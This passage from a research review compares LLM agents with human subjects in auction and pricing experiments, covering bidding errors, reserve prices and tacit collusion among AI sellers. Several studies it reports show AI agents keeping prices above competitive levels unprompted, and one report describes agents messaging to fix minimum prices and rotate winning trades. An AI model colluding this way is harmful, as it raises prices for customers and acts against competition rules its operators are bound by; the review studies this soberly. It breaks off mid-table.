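| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 53.1% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 1.4% |
| Clock with hidden exits, related values | 5.8% | – | 1.3% | – | 0.5% | – |
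| Second-price, independent values | 5.6% | 54.9% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Clock with announced exits, related values | 3.5% | – | – | 5.7% | 0.8% | – |

Dashes mark auctions with eight or fewer usable bids. GPT-5-mini produced no usable bids in the clock auctions because it stated the best strategy instead of answering at each price. The errors in the two common-value rows are on a different scale from the rest.

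The models' errors differed in size from people's. Shah and colleagues estimated a plausible range for the human error in each of the five auctions where bidders know their own value. No model's errors fell within the human range in more than two of those auctions.

People, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all erred in the same direction only in first-price auctions, where they mostly bid too high. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of the human errors were overbids, but 81% of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini's were underbids. Claude was the only model that mostly overbid in these auctions, as people did, and it mostly underbid in second-price auctions with related values.

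The models did better at reproducing which auctions people find harder. Of the ten possible pairs among five auctions, GPT-4o's errors put eight in the human order and two in the opposite order, for a rank correlation of (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60. Claude and Gemini each scored 0.67 across four auctions. Llama-3-8B reversed the human order of the three sealed-bid auctions. GPT-5-mini's errors in those auctions were too small for their order to mean much.

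Shah and colleagues also built a simplified eBay auction for GPT-4o, with three bidders and ten bidding periods. With a fixed deadline, the eventual winner made their last bid in the final period in 19 of 30 auctions (63%). Under a rule that extended the auction after a late change of leader, the winner made their last bid in the last scheduled period in 2 of 30 (7%). The direction of the change matches the difference between eBay and Amazon, but its size cannot be compared with human results because nobody ran this simplified version with people.

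Shah and colleagues conclude that AI bidders can help an auction designer choose which formats to test on people, but cannot predict how far people will overbid or how much revenue an auction will raise.

### How much can the rebuilt data support?

The human error of 24.8% in first-price auctions is probably too high. With five bidders, someone who bids their full value is 25% above equilibrium, so an error of 24.8% would mean that people bid about their full value on average. Shah and colleagues describe the human bids as "essentially at value". But in the experiment they used, Kagel and Levin found that 92% of bids were more than 5 cents below value. If people with a value of 100 typically bid 90, the error would be only about 12.5%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match all of the 1993 study's published statistics at once.

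The human first-price figure also comes from groups of five bidders, while the AI auctions had three. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of value, so bidding full value is a 50% error, compared with 25% in groups of five. Claude's 24.1% and the human 24.8% therefore correspond to quite different bids, even though the percentages are almost identical.

The ranking of the auctions by difficulty is more certain. First-price auctions would still be harder for people than second-price ones even with an error of 12.5%. The researchers also varied the details of their reconstruction 2,000 times, and first-price auctions were harder every time. The clock auction with hidden exits was easier than the sealed second-price auction in 93% of these variations.

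Still, with only five auctions, a random ranking would match the human order at least as well as GPT-4o's did about 12% of the time. The correlation stayed positive whenever Shah and colleagues resampled the AI bids and varied the human figures. This shows that the ranking is stable, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4o finds the same auctions hard for the same reasons as people.

### One habit for every payment rule

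A simpler explanation for part of the ranking is that GPT-4o bids much the same way under every payment rule. Zhu and colleagues found that it bid on average 82% of value in first-price auctions and 88% in both second-price and third-price auctions. Someone who always bids 85% of value against two rivals is about 28% above equilibrium in a first-price auction and 15% below it in a second-price one. First-price auctions then look harder, even though the bidder's strategy is the same in both. The Houston students, by contrast, mostly bid below value in first-price auctions and above it in the other two.

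Before each bid, the agents wrote a short plan. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bid. When a plan included an amount, the agent nearly always bid close to it, so the mistake was usually already in the plan.

The clock largely corrected this. In sealed second-price auctions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B bid $0.50 to $5.30 below value on average, for items worth up to $49. With a clock, they dropped out $0.10 to $1.20 below value. The improvement did not depend on stating the right rule. Claude's average error was 27 cents when its stated plan was to stay until the price reached its value, and 43 cents when it was not.

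Explanations helped in sealed auctions too. Telling the agents that a bid decides whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. When the explanation also set out what happens if they win or lose, the error fell to $1.29. But asking the agents to think about what the other players would do raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. The best bid in a second-price auction does not depend on the rivals, so thinking about them was a distraction.

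Shah and colleagues also looked for learning over 15 repeated auctions and found none. GPT-4o's average error in first-price auctions was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five.

### Newer models and unfamiliar wording

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhu and colleagues also tested newer models in second-price auctions: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models' average error was only 3 cents, and many of their plans included a proof that bidding one's value is best.

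A small change in wording misled two of the models. The researchers described the same auction as having a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5 had been bidding exactly its value, but its average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction instead of the one it was in. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. A similar description had no reliable effect on people in an experiment by Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas.

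Older models were also sensitive to wording. When Shah and colleagues described a sealed bid as an automatic exit price on an imaginary clock, GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. People bid more truthfully when given this kind of description.

### AI bidders and the winner's curse

When the item's value was unknown, all five models in the study by Shah and colleagues made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as humans do. Even GPT-5-mini, which bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it, made substantial errors in these auctions.

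GPT-4o also lost more when there were more bidders, as people do. In first-price auctions, winners lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. With seven bidders, no winner made a profit. In second-price auctions, winners made an average of $1.30 with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven.

In the study's standard version of this auction, the item is worth between $20 and $29, and the prompt gives that range. Each bidder's estimate can be off by up to $20 in either direction, so it contains little useful information. If these auctions used the same numbers, winners in the seven-bidder version paid about $30 on average, more than the item could be worth. In that case, bidders could have avoided the worst of these losses by never bidding above $29.

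In all these auctions, the AI agents bid only against copies of themselves. They usually met only once, so they had little chance to keep bids low together. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) examines that possibility with pairs of AI bidders in repeated first-price auctions.

### Setting a minimum price

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared 40 human auction sellers with 40 AI agents from each of three models. Each agent received the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant. In each of 60 rounds, sellers chose a reserve price, the lowest price at which they would sell, between 0 and 100. The computer then ran a second-price auction with 1, 4, 7 or 10 simulated buyers. If only one buyer's value exceeded the reserve price, that buyer paid the reserve price.

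Most of these buyers would pay very little, and a few would pay a lot. A single buyer accepts a reserve price of r with probability 1 − (r/100)^(1/3), so the seller's expected profit is r times that probability. Profit is highest when r is about 42, where the item sells a quarter of the time and the expected profit is 10.5. The best reserve price is the same with more buyers, because it affects the price only when all but one of them have dropped out, which leaves the seller facing a single buyer.

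| Sellers | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The AI agents earned slightly more than people, but not because they had found the best reserve price. Profits were similar because the reserve price has little effect on them when there are many buyers. Always setting a reserve price of 42 should earn about 38 per round on average, and setting none should earn about 33.

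People wrongly raised their reserve prices as the number of buyers grew, to nearly 40 with ten buyers. The AI agents made a milder version of this mistake. The Claude agents raised theirs from about 15 with one buyer to about 25 with four, close to what people did, and then stopped raising them. GPT-4o set an average reserve price of only 2 with one buyer, which is when the reserve price matters most. A reserve price of 2 brings an expected profit of about 1.5, compared with 10.5 for a reserve price of 42.

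The clearest difference was that the AI agents varied less than the human sellers. The humans used the whole range from 0 to 100, while no AI agent went above 80 and most stayed within a narrow band. Repeating the experiment added almost no variety, since the correlations between runs were above 0.99.

Feng and colleagues then varied the agents' instructions about risk. Agents told to seek risk set higher reserve prices, but the prices still clustered together. Agents told to avoid risk behaved much as they had with no instruction, which suggests that they were cautious by default.

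In another test, each agent saw the first 30 rounds of one person's choices and had to continue in the same way. This roughly halved the gap between the agent's choices and that person's, from 0.62 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. When the researchers asked agents to maximise profit using the same record, the gap was about 0.40, even when the prompt added that the best reserve price is the same for any number of buyers. The human examples seem to have influenced the agents more than the theory did. But the imitating agents wrote their last 30 prices all at once, without seeing the results of each round, so the comparison with their normal behaviour is not exact.

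Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, reached a similar conclusion from nine experiments on business decisions, including this one. The LLMs usually reproduced the main effect, such as higher reserve prices with more buyers, but often not the spread of human choices. Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings fairly consistently brought the spread closer to that of people, while asking the models to reason first helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In the reserve-price experiment by Feng and colleagues, however, changing the temperature made little difference.

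## Do AI sellers keep prices higher than human sellers do?

The sellers in the reserve-price experiment had no competitors. When AI agents compete for the same customers, they often keep prices well above the competitive level, even though nobody asks them to and they cannot talk to each other. It is uncertain whether they do this more than people do, because the main AI pricing experiments have not been repeated with human sellers. The clearest sign of a difference comes from markets with three or more sellers, where people usually compete hard and AI agents sometimes don't.

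### How prices stay high without an agreement

In Bertrand competition, sellers choose prices and customers choose where to buy. If the goods are identical, everyone buys from the cheapest seller, so sellers gain by undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. If the goods differ, some customers stay with the more expensive seller, so undercutting stops at a higher price.

Most of the AI pricing experiments use a market of the second kind, with two sellers who each pay $1 to make a unit. The one-period Nash price, at which neither would gain by changing its price alone if they met only once, is $1.47. A single owner of both firms would charge the monopoly price of $1.92. The market's demand formula gives these profits per period:

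| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

Any price above $1.47 is supracompetitive. If both sellers charge $1.92 and will never meet again, A can earn an extra $7 by cutting its price to $1.66. But if they meet every period, B can retaliate by charging $1.47. Once A has to match that price, it earns $22 instead of $34, so even one period of retaliation costs A $12, more than the $7 it gained from the price cut. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high by responding to each other in this way, without any agreement or communication.

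Tacit collusion is harder with more sellers. The laboratory market in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) has two sellers with no costs, who choose whole-number prices, and 60 simulated customers, who buy from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 4. After each round, there is a 95% chance of another. At a price of 4, each seller earns 120 per round. Undercutting to 3 brings in 180 once, but if the rival then charges 1 forever, each seller earns only 30 per round. Sticking to 4 is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 40%. If four sellers shared the same customers, each would earn only 60 at a price of 4, while undercutting would still bring in 180, so the chance of another round would have to be at least 73%.

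Theory therefore allows both high and low prices, whether there are two sellers or four. It does not predict which price the sellers will settle on, so researchers have to run the experiment.

In Cournot competition, sellers choose how much to produce, and total production determines the price. Suppose the price is $12 minus $1 for each unit that two sellers produce, and production is free. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns $16. If both produced only 3, the price would rise from $4 to $6 and each would earn $18. But either could then earn $20 by going back to 4 units while the other stayed at 3.

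### What human sellers do

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found in 2004 that human sellers in Cournot markets collude less as their number grows. Pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three produced about as much as the Nash equilibrium predicts, and groups of four or five never colluded.

Human sellers can compete just as strongly. In *How much you talk matters*, Lee and Hoffman (2020) had people set prices in groups of three, where the lowest price won the sale. During the first ten rounds, when they could not communicate, profits in every group fell to zero.

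These results may depend on how long people play, since people who seem unable to collude in a short experiment may do so in a longer one. *From Imitation to Collusion* describes a Cournot experiment that lasted 1,200 periods. Participants did not know how their profits were calculated, but saw every seller's output and profit after each period. The markets became highly competitive within 50 periods. After 100 periods, however, production began to fall and eventually reached clearly collusive levels.

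### Two AI sellers over 300 periods

Concern about software that colludes by itself predates LLMs. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in the market with the $1.47 Nash price. These programs learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. They ended up charging more than the Nash price, and they punished a rival's price cut with several periods of lower prices. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so firms seemed unlikely to use them.

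LLMs need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put them in the same market. They chose GPT-4 for the main experiment because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller.

In each period, an agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was an AI agent.

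The researchers compared two prompts. In both, they told the agent to explore many strategies and to make the user's long-run profit its top priority. In the first, they added that it should not do anything that undermined profitability. In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. They ran 21 trials of 300 periods with each prompt, and both sellers in a trial used the same one.

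In the last 50 periods, prices were above the Nash price with both prompts. They averaged $1.69 with the second prompt, about halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. They were usually much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profits were close to the maximum. Agents given the second prompt's hint about lower prices did not know more about how price affects sales than the other agents did. When the researchers asked whether a lower price usually sells more, agents with either prompt always said yes.

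The results were similar when demand varied randomly and when one seller's product was better. The AI agents' average price also stayed at $1.69 when the researchers changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. In theory, this change should weaken collusion, because sellers who care less about the future have less to fear from retaliation. Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted found such an effect in people in 1993. The comparison with people is loose, since the agents were only told to prefer early profit.

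Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was $1.79 and the median was $1.72. They describe prices as about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels, which fits the median, but the average was about 70% of the way from Nash to monopoly. Average profits were about 43% of the way. After two years of progress in LLMs, the agents still did not price competitively, although their profits were no longer close to the monopoly level.

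The researchers also ran first-price auctions with two bidders who both valued the item at the same amount. If they met only once, each should bid the full value and make no profit. Agents told that higher bids win more often bid almost the full value, and their profits averaged 0.6% of it. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments averaged 11.5%. Two bidders who always bid nothing would each earn 50% on average, so the agents given the second prompt earned about a quarter of what perfect collusion would bring.

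### Does fear of a price war raise prices?

GPT-4's written plans suggest that it kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But those 239 are a tiny share of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, and a model's stated reasons may not drive its decisions.

To test whether sentences about avoiding price wars affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's plan with one of these sentences, and had the agent set its price again. Across 3,024 tests, prices were about 4 cents higher than in the original runs. The effect was larger with the second prompt (6 cents) than with the first (2 cents), perhaps because agents with the first prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars.

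The test also deleted the agent's insights, and that deletion alone could have changed its price. But when the researchers deleted the insights and inserted a sentence about undercutting, prices fell by about 4 cents, so the content of the inserted sentence matters. These tests measure the effect on a single decision, so they do not show how much of the gap between $1.47 and the agents' usual prices comes from trying to avoid a price war.

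### How the agent's information changes the price

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same model can set prices close to the monopoly level or the Nash level, depending on the information it receives. Most of the experiments used Gemini 3 Flash.

In the first market, the agents sold identical goods, so the cheapest seller got every customer. Each unit cost €2.00 to make, and customers would pay up to €7.20. In one set-up, the agents chose a price every period after seeing a full record of recent prices, including their rival's. They kept prices high, and customers received only 15% of the gains from trade. In another set-up, the agents saw only a summary of how well their own past prices had worked. They assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and a program used those probabilities to draw prices for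 the next 25 or 50 periods. Customers then received 95% of the gains.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the agents chose probabilities instead of a single price. They fell roughly halfway to the Nash level when the researchers either hid the rival's prices or replaced the full record with a summary, and fell further when they did both. Shortening the record had no such effect. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so these are rough estimates of the effects.

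When the agents saw the full record and their rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw summaries and could not see the rival's prices. An agent that cannot see its rival's prices has trouble noticing that its own price cuts provoke retaliation, and mostly searches for the price that has recently earned the most.

Written notes also help an agent find a good price when it has no competitors. When Fish and colleagues erased GPT-4's plans and insights after every period, it settled on the monopoly price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 12 when it kept them.

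Not all studies of this market find high prices. The consultancy Keystone ran it eight times with each of GPT-4o and o3-mini, for 3,000 periods per run, and prices settled at the Nash level. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests by Fish and others, uses this market to measure how readily a model colludes. Fish and colleagues report that various Claude and Gemini models tend to charge high prices, to varying degrees.

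The table shows how far prices were from the Nash level (0%) to the monopoly level (100%).

| Study | Model and set-up | Runs | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-4, first prompt | 21 | Usually well above the next row, sometimes over 100% |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-4, second prompt | 21 | 48% |
| Fish and colleagues | GPT-5.2, first prompt | 21 | 70% |
| Bichler and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, full record with rival's prices | 5 | About 100% |
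| Bichler and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, summary without rival's prices, new decision every 50 periods | 5 | 13% |
| Keystone | GPT-4o or o3-mini, 3,000 periods | 16 | About 0% |

### AI sellers that choose quantities

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had pairs of GPT-4 agents choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. In nine runs of 300 periods, average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the Nash price. Some agents produced only half the Nash quantity. Profits were usually above the Nash level too, although the two sellers did not always share them evenly.

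With five sellers of different sizes, prices were still 12% to 32% above the Nash level. The four largest sellers held back production. The smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its Nash quantity and benefited from the high price the others maintained. Its profits were sometimes more than double the Nash level.

A much shorter experiment, in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), had a different result. Groups of two or three LLM suppliers chose quantities without knowing each other's decisions, and production moved towards the Nash equilibrium. The pairs had only ten rounds, which may have been too few for collusion to develop.

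Sellers of several products can also avoid competition by specialising in different ones. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that LLMs in such a market divided the products among themselves.

### Are the agents colluding or failing to compete?

Sellers may charge high prices without colluding, because they are slow to discover that a lower price would earn them more. In Struski and colleagues' double auctions, for example, some sellers cut their prices by only a cent at a time.

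Deshpande and Jacobson argue that their agents restricted production deliberately. GPT-4 found the best response in all three runs against a program that always produced the Nash quantity. It also reached the Nash equilibrium in all three runs against a program that always chose the most profitable response to the previous period. Production stayed low only when GPT-4 faced another GPT-4 agent. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could learn from its sales and profits.

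Their other arguments are weaker. They note that the agents chose nearly optimal investments, but the best investment was almost always the maximum allowed, so the agents only had to learn that more was better. They also show that if both sellers switched to best responses, the market would reach the Nash equilibrium in about three steps. But that calculation uses the market's formulas, which the agents didn't have. It is also harder to learn the best quantity when the rival is another LLM that is still changing its own quantity.

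In the pricing experiment, Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to lower their prices after their rival did, as tacit collusion requires, but only slightly. With the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. Even if the rival kept its price 10 cents lower, the agent's cut would eventually reach only about 2 cents.

At that rate, undercutting would be profitable. If a seller cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 and kept it there, its rival would eventually drop to about $1.87, and the seller would then earn about $39 per period, up from $34. The estimate is an average over mostly ordinary price changes, so the agents might punish a large cut more severely. But when Fish and colleagues paired an agent using the first prompt with one using the second, the second agent charged less and earned more.

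Prices above the monopoly level are another sign of error, since sellers who colluded perfectly would have no reason to charge so much. Bichler and colleagues do not claim that their agents' high prices are an equilibrium. That claim would require showing that no seller could earn much more over time by switching strategies while its rivals kept theirs. They also avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

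The evidence best supports an explanation between the two extremes. GPT-4 pays attention to its rival, and thoughts of a price war make it less willing to cut prices. But the sellers do not seem to respond to undercutting strongly enough to make it unprofitable. Keystone's runs were longer, and its results suggest that some agents discover that undercutting is profitable if they have enough time. However, Keystone also tested different models from Fish and colleagues, so the longer runs may not be the reason. Customers pay more either way, but high prices that depend on sellers' mistakes are less likely to last when one seller learns to compete.

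### More than two sellers

Varying the number of sellers gives the best comparison with people so far. Bichler and colleagues ran their identical-goods market once with three agents and once with four, and every agent used the full record of prices. With three or more sellers, the competitive price is between €2.00 and €2.26. With three agents, the price repeatedly fell towards that level and jumped back up, averaging about €5.20 over the last 100 periods. With four, attempts to raise the price failed at first, but from period 74 on, all four charged the maximum of €7.20 and split the profits equally.

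Human groups of this size behaved very differently in the experiments by Lee and Hoffman and by Huck, Normann and Oechssler. The five GPT-4 agents in the Cournot market also kept prices above the Nash level, which human groups of four or five did not do.

Still, this is weak evidence that AI agents collude more. Bichler and colleagues ran each of their larger markets only once. The sellers in the Cournot study had unequal market shares, and differences between sellers may make it harder to keep prices high, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports for AI agents. Lee and Hoffman's groups had only ten rounds before they could communicate, and the four AI agents had not settled on a high price after ten rounds either. *From Imitation to Collusion* suggests that people, too, can learn to keep production low if they play for hundreds of periods.

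People also differ in how they compete. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yi Han, David Huffman and Yiming Liu, in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high. Managers with weaker skills preferred undercutting, overestimated how profitable it would be, and got into more price wars. Whether AI agents charge more than people may therefore depend on which people they are compared with, since students in a short experiment may compete harder than experienced managers.

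### When sellers can talk

Human sellers collude much more easily when they can communicate. Fonseca and Normann found in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* that communication raised profits in Bertrand markets with any number of sellers. The gain was largest in medium-sized groups, probably because pairs can often collude without talking and large groups struggle to collude even when they can talk.

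The effect of communication depends on its kind and frequency. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) summarises earlier experiments in which restricted messages usually brought small, temporary gains, while free conversation had large and lasting effects. In the second half of Lee and Hoffman's experiment, some groups could send text messages before every round, and others only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round. All the groups tried to raise the price, but only those that could text before every round kept it high, and over time they approached the highest possible joint profit.

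AI sellers also use messages to coordinate with each other. The online forum report *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other. Their prompt told them to maximise profit and did not suggest that they coordinate. Sellers running on models from every major developer still proposed minimum prices, and some took turns winning the best trades. One agent running on Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid."

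The LLM o3 read the records of the games and scored them for anti-competitive conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.

These figures show that many agents tried to fix prices, but not how much prices rose as a result. The scores depend on o3's judgement of what the agents wrote and did, and the report does not compare prices with those in markets without messages. The prompt may also have discouraged caution, since it described risk checks as someone else's job. No people played the same game, so the scores can't be used to judge whether AI agents are quicker to propose a cartel than human sellers are.

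*Smart agent based modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) reports that communication affected AI sellers in a Bertrand market too. Two LLM sellers kept prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The results also differed between English and Portuguese.

The closest match to a human experiment is a repeat of Lee and Hoffman's study with LLMs as the sellers. Lee (2026), in *Bertrand_AI*, published the full records of 240 groups of three AI sellers, including every price and message and a one-sentence reason for each price. The groups were run under six rules for how often sellers could communicate. In half of the groups, all three sellers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the other half, one ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one on GPT-4o and one on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

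The description of the data reports no results. An analysis could check whether AI sellers, like the human groups, compete profits down to zero when they cannot talk, and whether they need to talk before every round to keep prices up. The AI groups played 30 rounds instead of 20, so the fairest comparison would match rounds in which the sellers had the same opportunities to communicate.

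## What changes when AI agents face people, other models or other algorithms?

Most pricing experiments with AI agents fill the market with copies of one LLM. In a real market, one seller might use an LLM from Google, another an LLM from OpenAI and a third an older pricing program, while a fourth sets prices by hand. Experiments with mixed markets suggest that prices depend more on which sellers are in the market than on whether the sellers differ. Some LLMs raise prices wherever they sell, while impatient agents and people who override their software lower them.

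In theory, mixing different agents in a market could make it easier or harder for them to coordinate. Sellers who keep prices high without talking have to guess how rivals will react to a price cut, which should be easier when the rival runs on the same LLM. Sellers who share a model may also raise and lower their prices together even if they ignore each other. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) finds in a theoretical model that consumers are worse off when firms' algorithms are more closely correlated. But similarity can also hurt the agents. *The Symmetry Trap* shows that identical learning agents can get stuck when the best outcome requires them to take different roles, such as one being aggressive and the other backing down.

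### How a shared model could raise prices

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers who take price recommendations from the same LLM. Each seller charges either a high price or a low one. Suppose each earns 3 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If the prices differ, the low-price seller earns 3.5 and the high-price seller 1.5. Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so competition should lead both to choose it.

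At any moment, the LLM leans towards either high or low prices, and the leaning is the same for both sellers. Each recommendation matches that leaning with a fixed probability. The table shows the outcomes for the profits above if the LLM leans high half the time.

| Chance that a recommendation matches the leaning | Average profit after a high recommendation | Average profit after a low recommendation |
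|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| 60% | 2.28 | 2.72 |

At 90%, the two sellers usually receive the same recommendation, so a seller who charges the high price usually has a rival who does too, and high prices look more profitable. If the LLM's provider retrains it on the sellers' results, the LLM will lean towards high prices more often. At 60%, the sellers often receive different recommendations, so the high-price seller loses customers and retraining makes the LLM lean towards low prices more often.

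With these profits, high prices can last only if the chance of a match is above about 79%. Even then, the outcome depends on how often the LLM leans high at the start. When the chance of a match is 90%, an LLM that initially leans high more than about 8% of the time ends up doing so about 92% of the time, while one that starts below 8% ends up always leaning low.

The retraining goes wrong because it compares the profits that followed high and low price recommendations, instead of estimating what a seller would have earned by charging a different price. As a result, it attributes profit to the seller's high price when that profit comes from the rival also charging a high price.

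Firms could cause this by accident if they set an LLM's temperature near zero, which makes its recommendations match its leaning more often. In a revised version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), Cao and Hu conclude that markets become more competitive if sellers use different AI providers or ignore some of the advice. These theoretical results depend on the provider retraining the LLM on sellers' prices and profits. In the pricing experiments nobody retrains the LLM between periods, so the high prices there must have another cause.

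### Unequal patience and unequal information

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues used the market with a Nash price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The researchers ran each set-up ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, and stopped a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

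In theory, whether a seller keeps its price high should depend on its patience and on whether its rival can detect a price cut. In this market, a seller who undercuts the monopoly price gains about $7 once, then loses about $12 in every later period if the rival retaliates forever. Keeping the price high is worthwhile only if the seller values a dollar of profit next period at 37 cents (7/19 of a dollar) or more today. If the rival has only a 50% chance of noticing the cut, the threshold rises to 54 cents (7/13).

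In the prompt, patient agents were told to value the next period's profit at 95% of the current period's, and impatient agents to care only about the current period. In the unequal-information version, both agents were patient, but only one could see its rival's past prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
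| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One sees its rival's prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |

Two patient agents charged an average of $1.80, two impatient ones $1.47, and a mixed pair $1.62, which is close to the $1.64 midpoint of the first two prices. The impatient agent lowers the price, but there is no sign that the difference between the agents lowers it further. The patience result therefore doesn't quite show what Keppo and colleagues conclude, that collusion is fragile when sellers differ.

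The information result has a similar gap, because there was no pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices. Bichler and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices from both sellers lowers prices too. Still, unequal information can matter. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60, and the other learned it could charge $1.55 without provoking a response.

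Keppo and colleagues also ran five trials of each set-up with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged $2.31 on average, compared with $2.00 when one was impatient and $2.09 when only one could see its rival's prices. Differences between the agents again lowered the price, but all three prices were above the monopoly price. Under the market's demand formula, each seller earns about $24 per period if both charge $2.31 and $33 if both charge $2.00, so making one agent impatient probably helped the sellers as well as their customers.

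An instruction to avoid collusion had a much larger effect. It lowered the price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini agents to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1 and far below the Nash price.

### Adding more sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents had prices 36%, 11% and 3% above $1.47, the two-seller Nash price, which they use as the competitive level for every market. But the Nash price falls and the monopoly price rises as the number of sellers grows, so the table compares each market with its own benchmarks, calculated from the demand formula.

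| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | AI agents' price | Above own Nash price | Position between Nash (0%) and monopoly (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% | 26% |

Three agents settled on the monopoly price almost as quickly as two agents settled on their price. Four agents took much longer, and five never settled. The five agents still did not price competitively. Their lowest price in the final period was $1.51, so their average price in that period was at least that high.

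Each of these results comes from ten runs, so they are stronger evidence of a difference from people than the single runs by Bichler and colleagues. Human groups of three or more generally did not collude in the experiments by Huck, Normann and Oechssler. But those groups chose quantities rather than prices, and the AI agents had far more periods to settle on a high price.

### Four companies' models in one market

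Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, varied the models in the four-seller version of this market. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four companies, with as little reasoning as each allowed: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested each model with all four sellers using it, each pair of models with two sellers per model, and all four models together. Each of these 11 markets ran 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

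The table shows the results for the last 50 periods. In the profit column, 0% is the Nash profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The percentage can be negative if prices are so high that customers leave or so low that sellers lose money.

| Sellers' models | Average price | Share of possible extra profit | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
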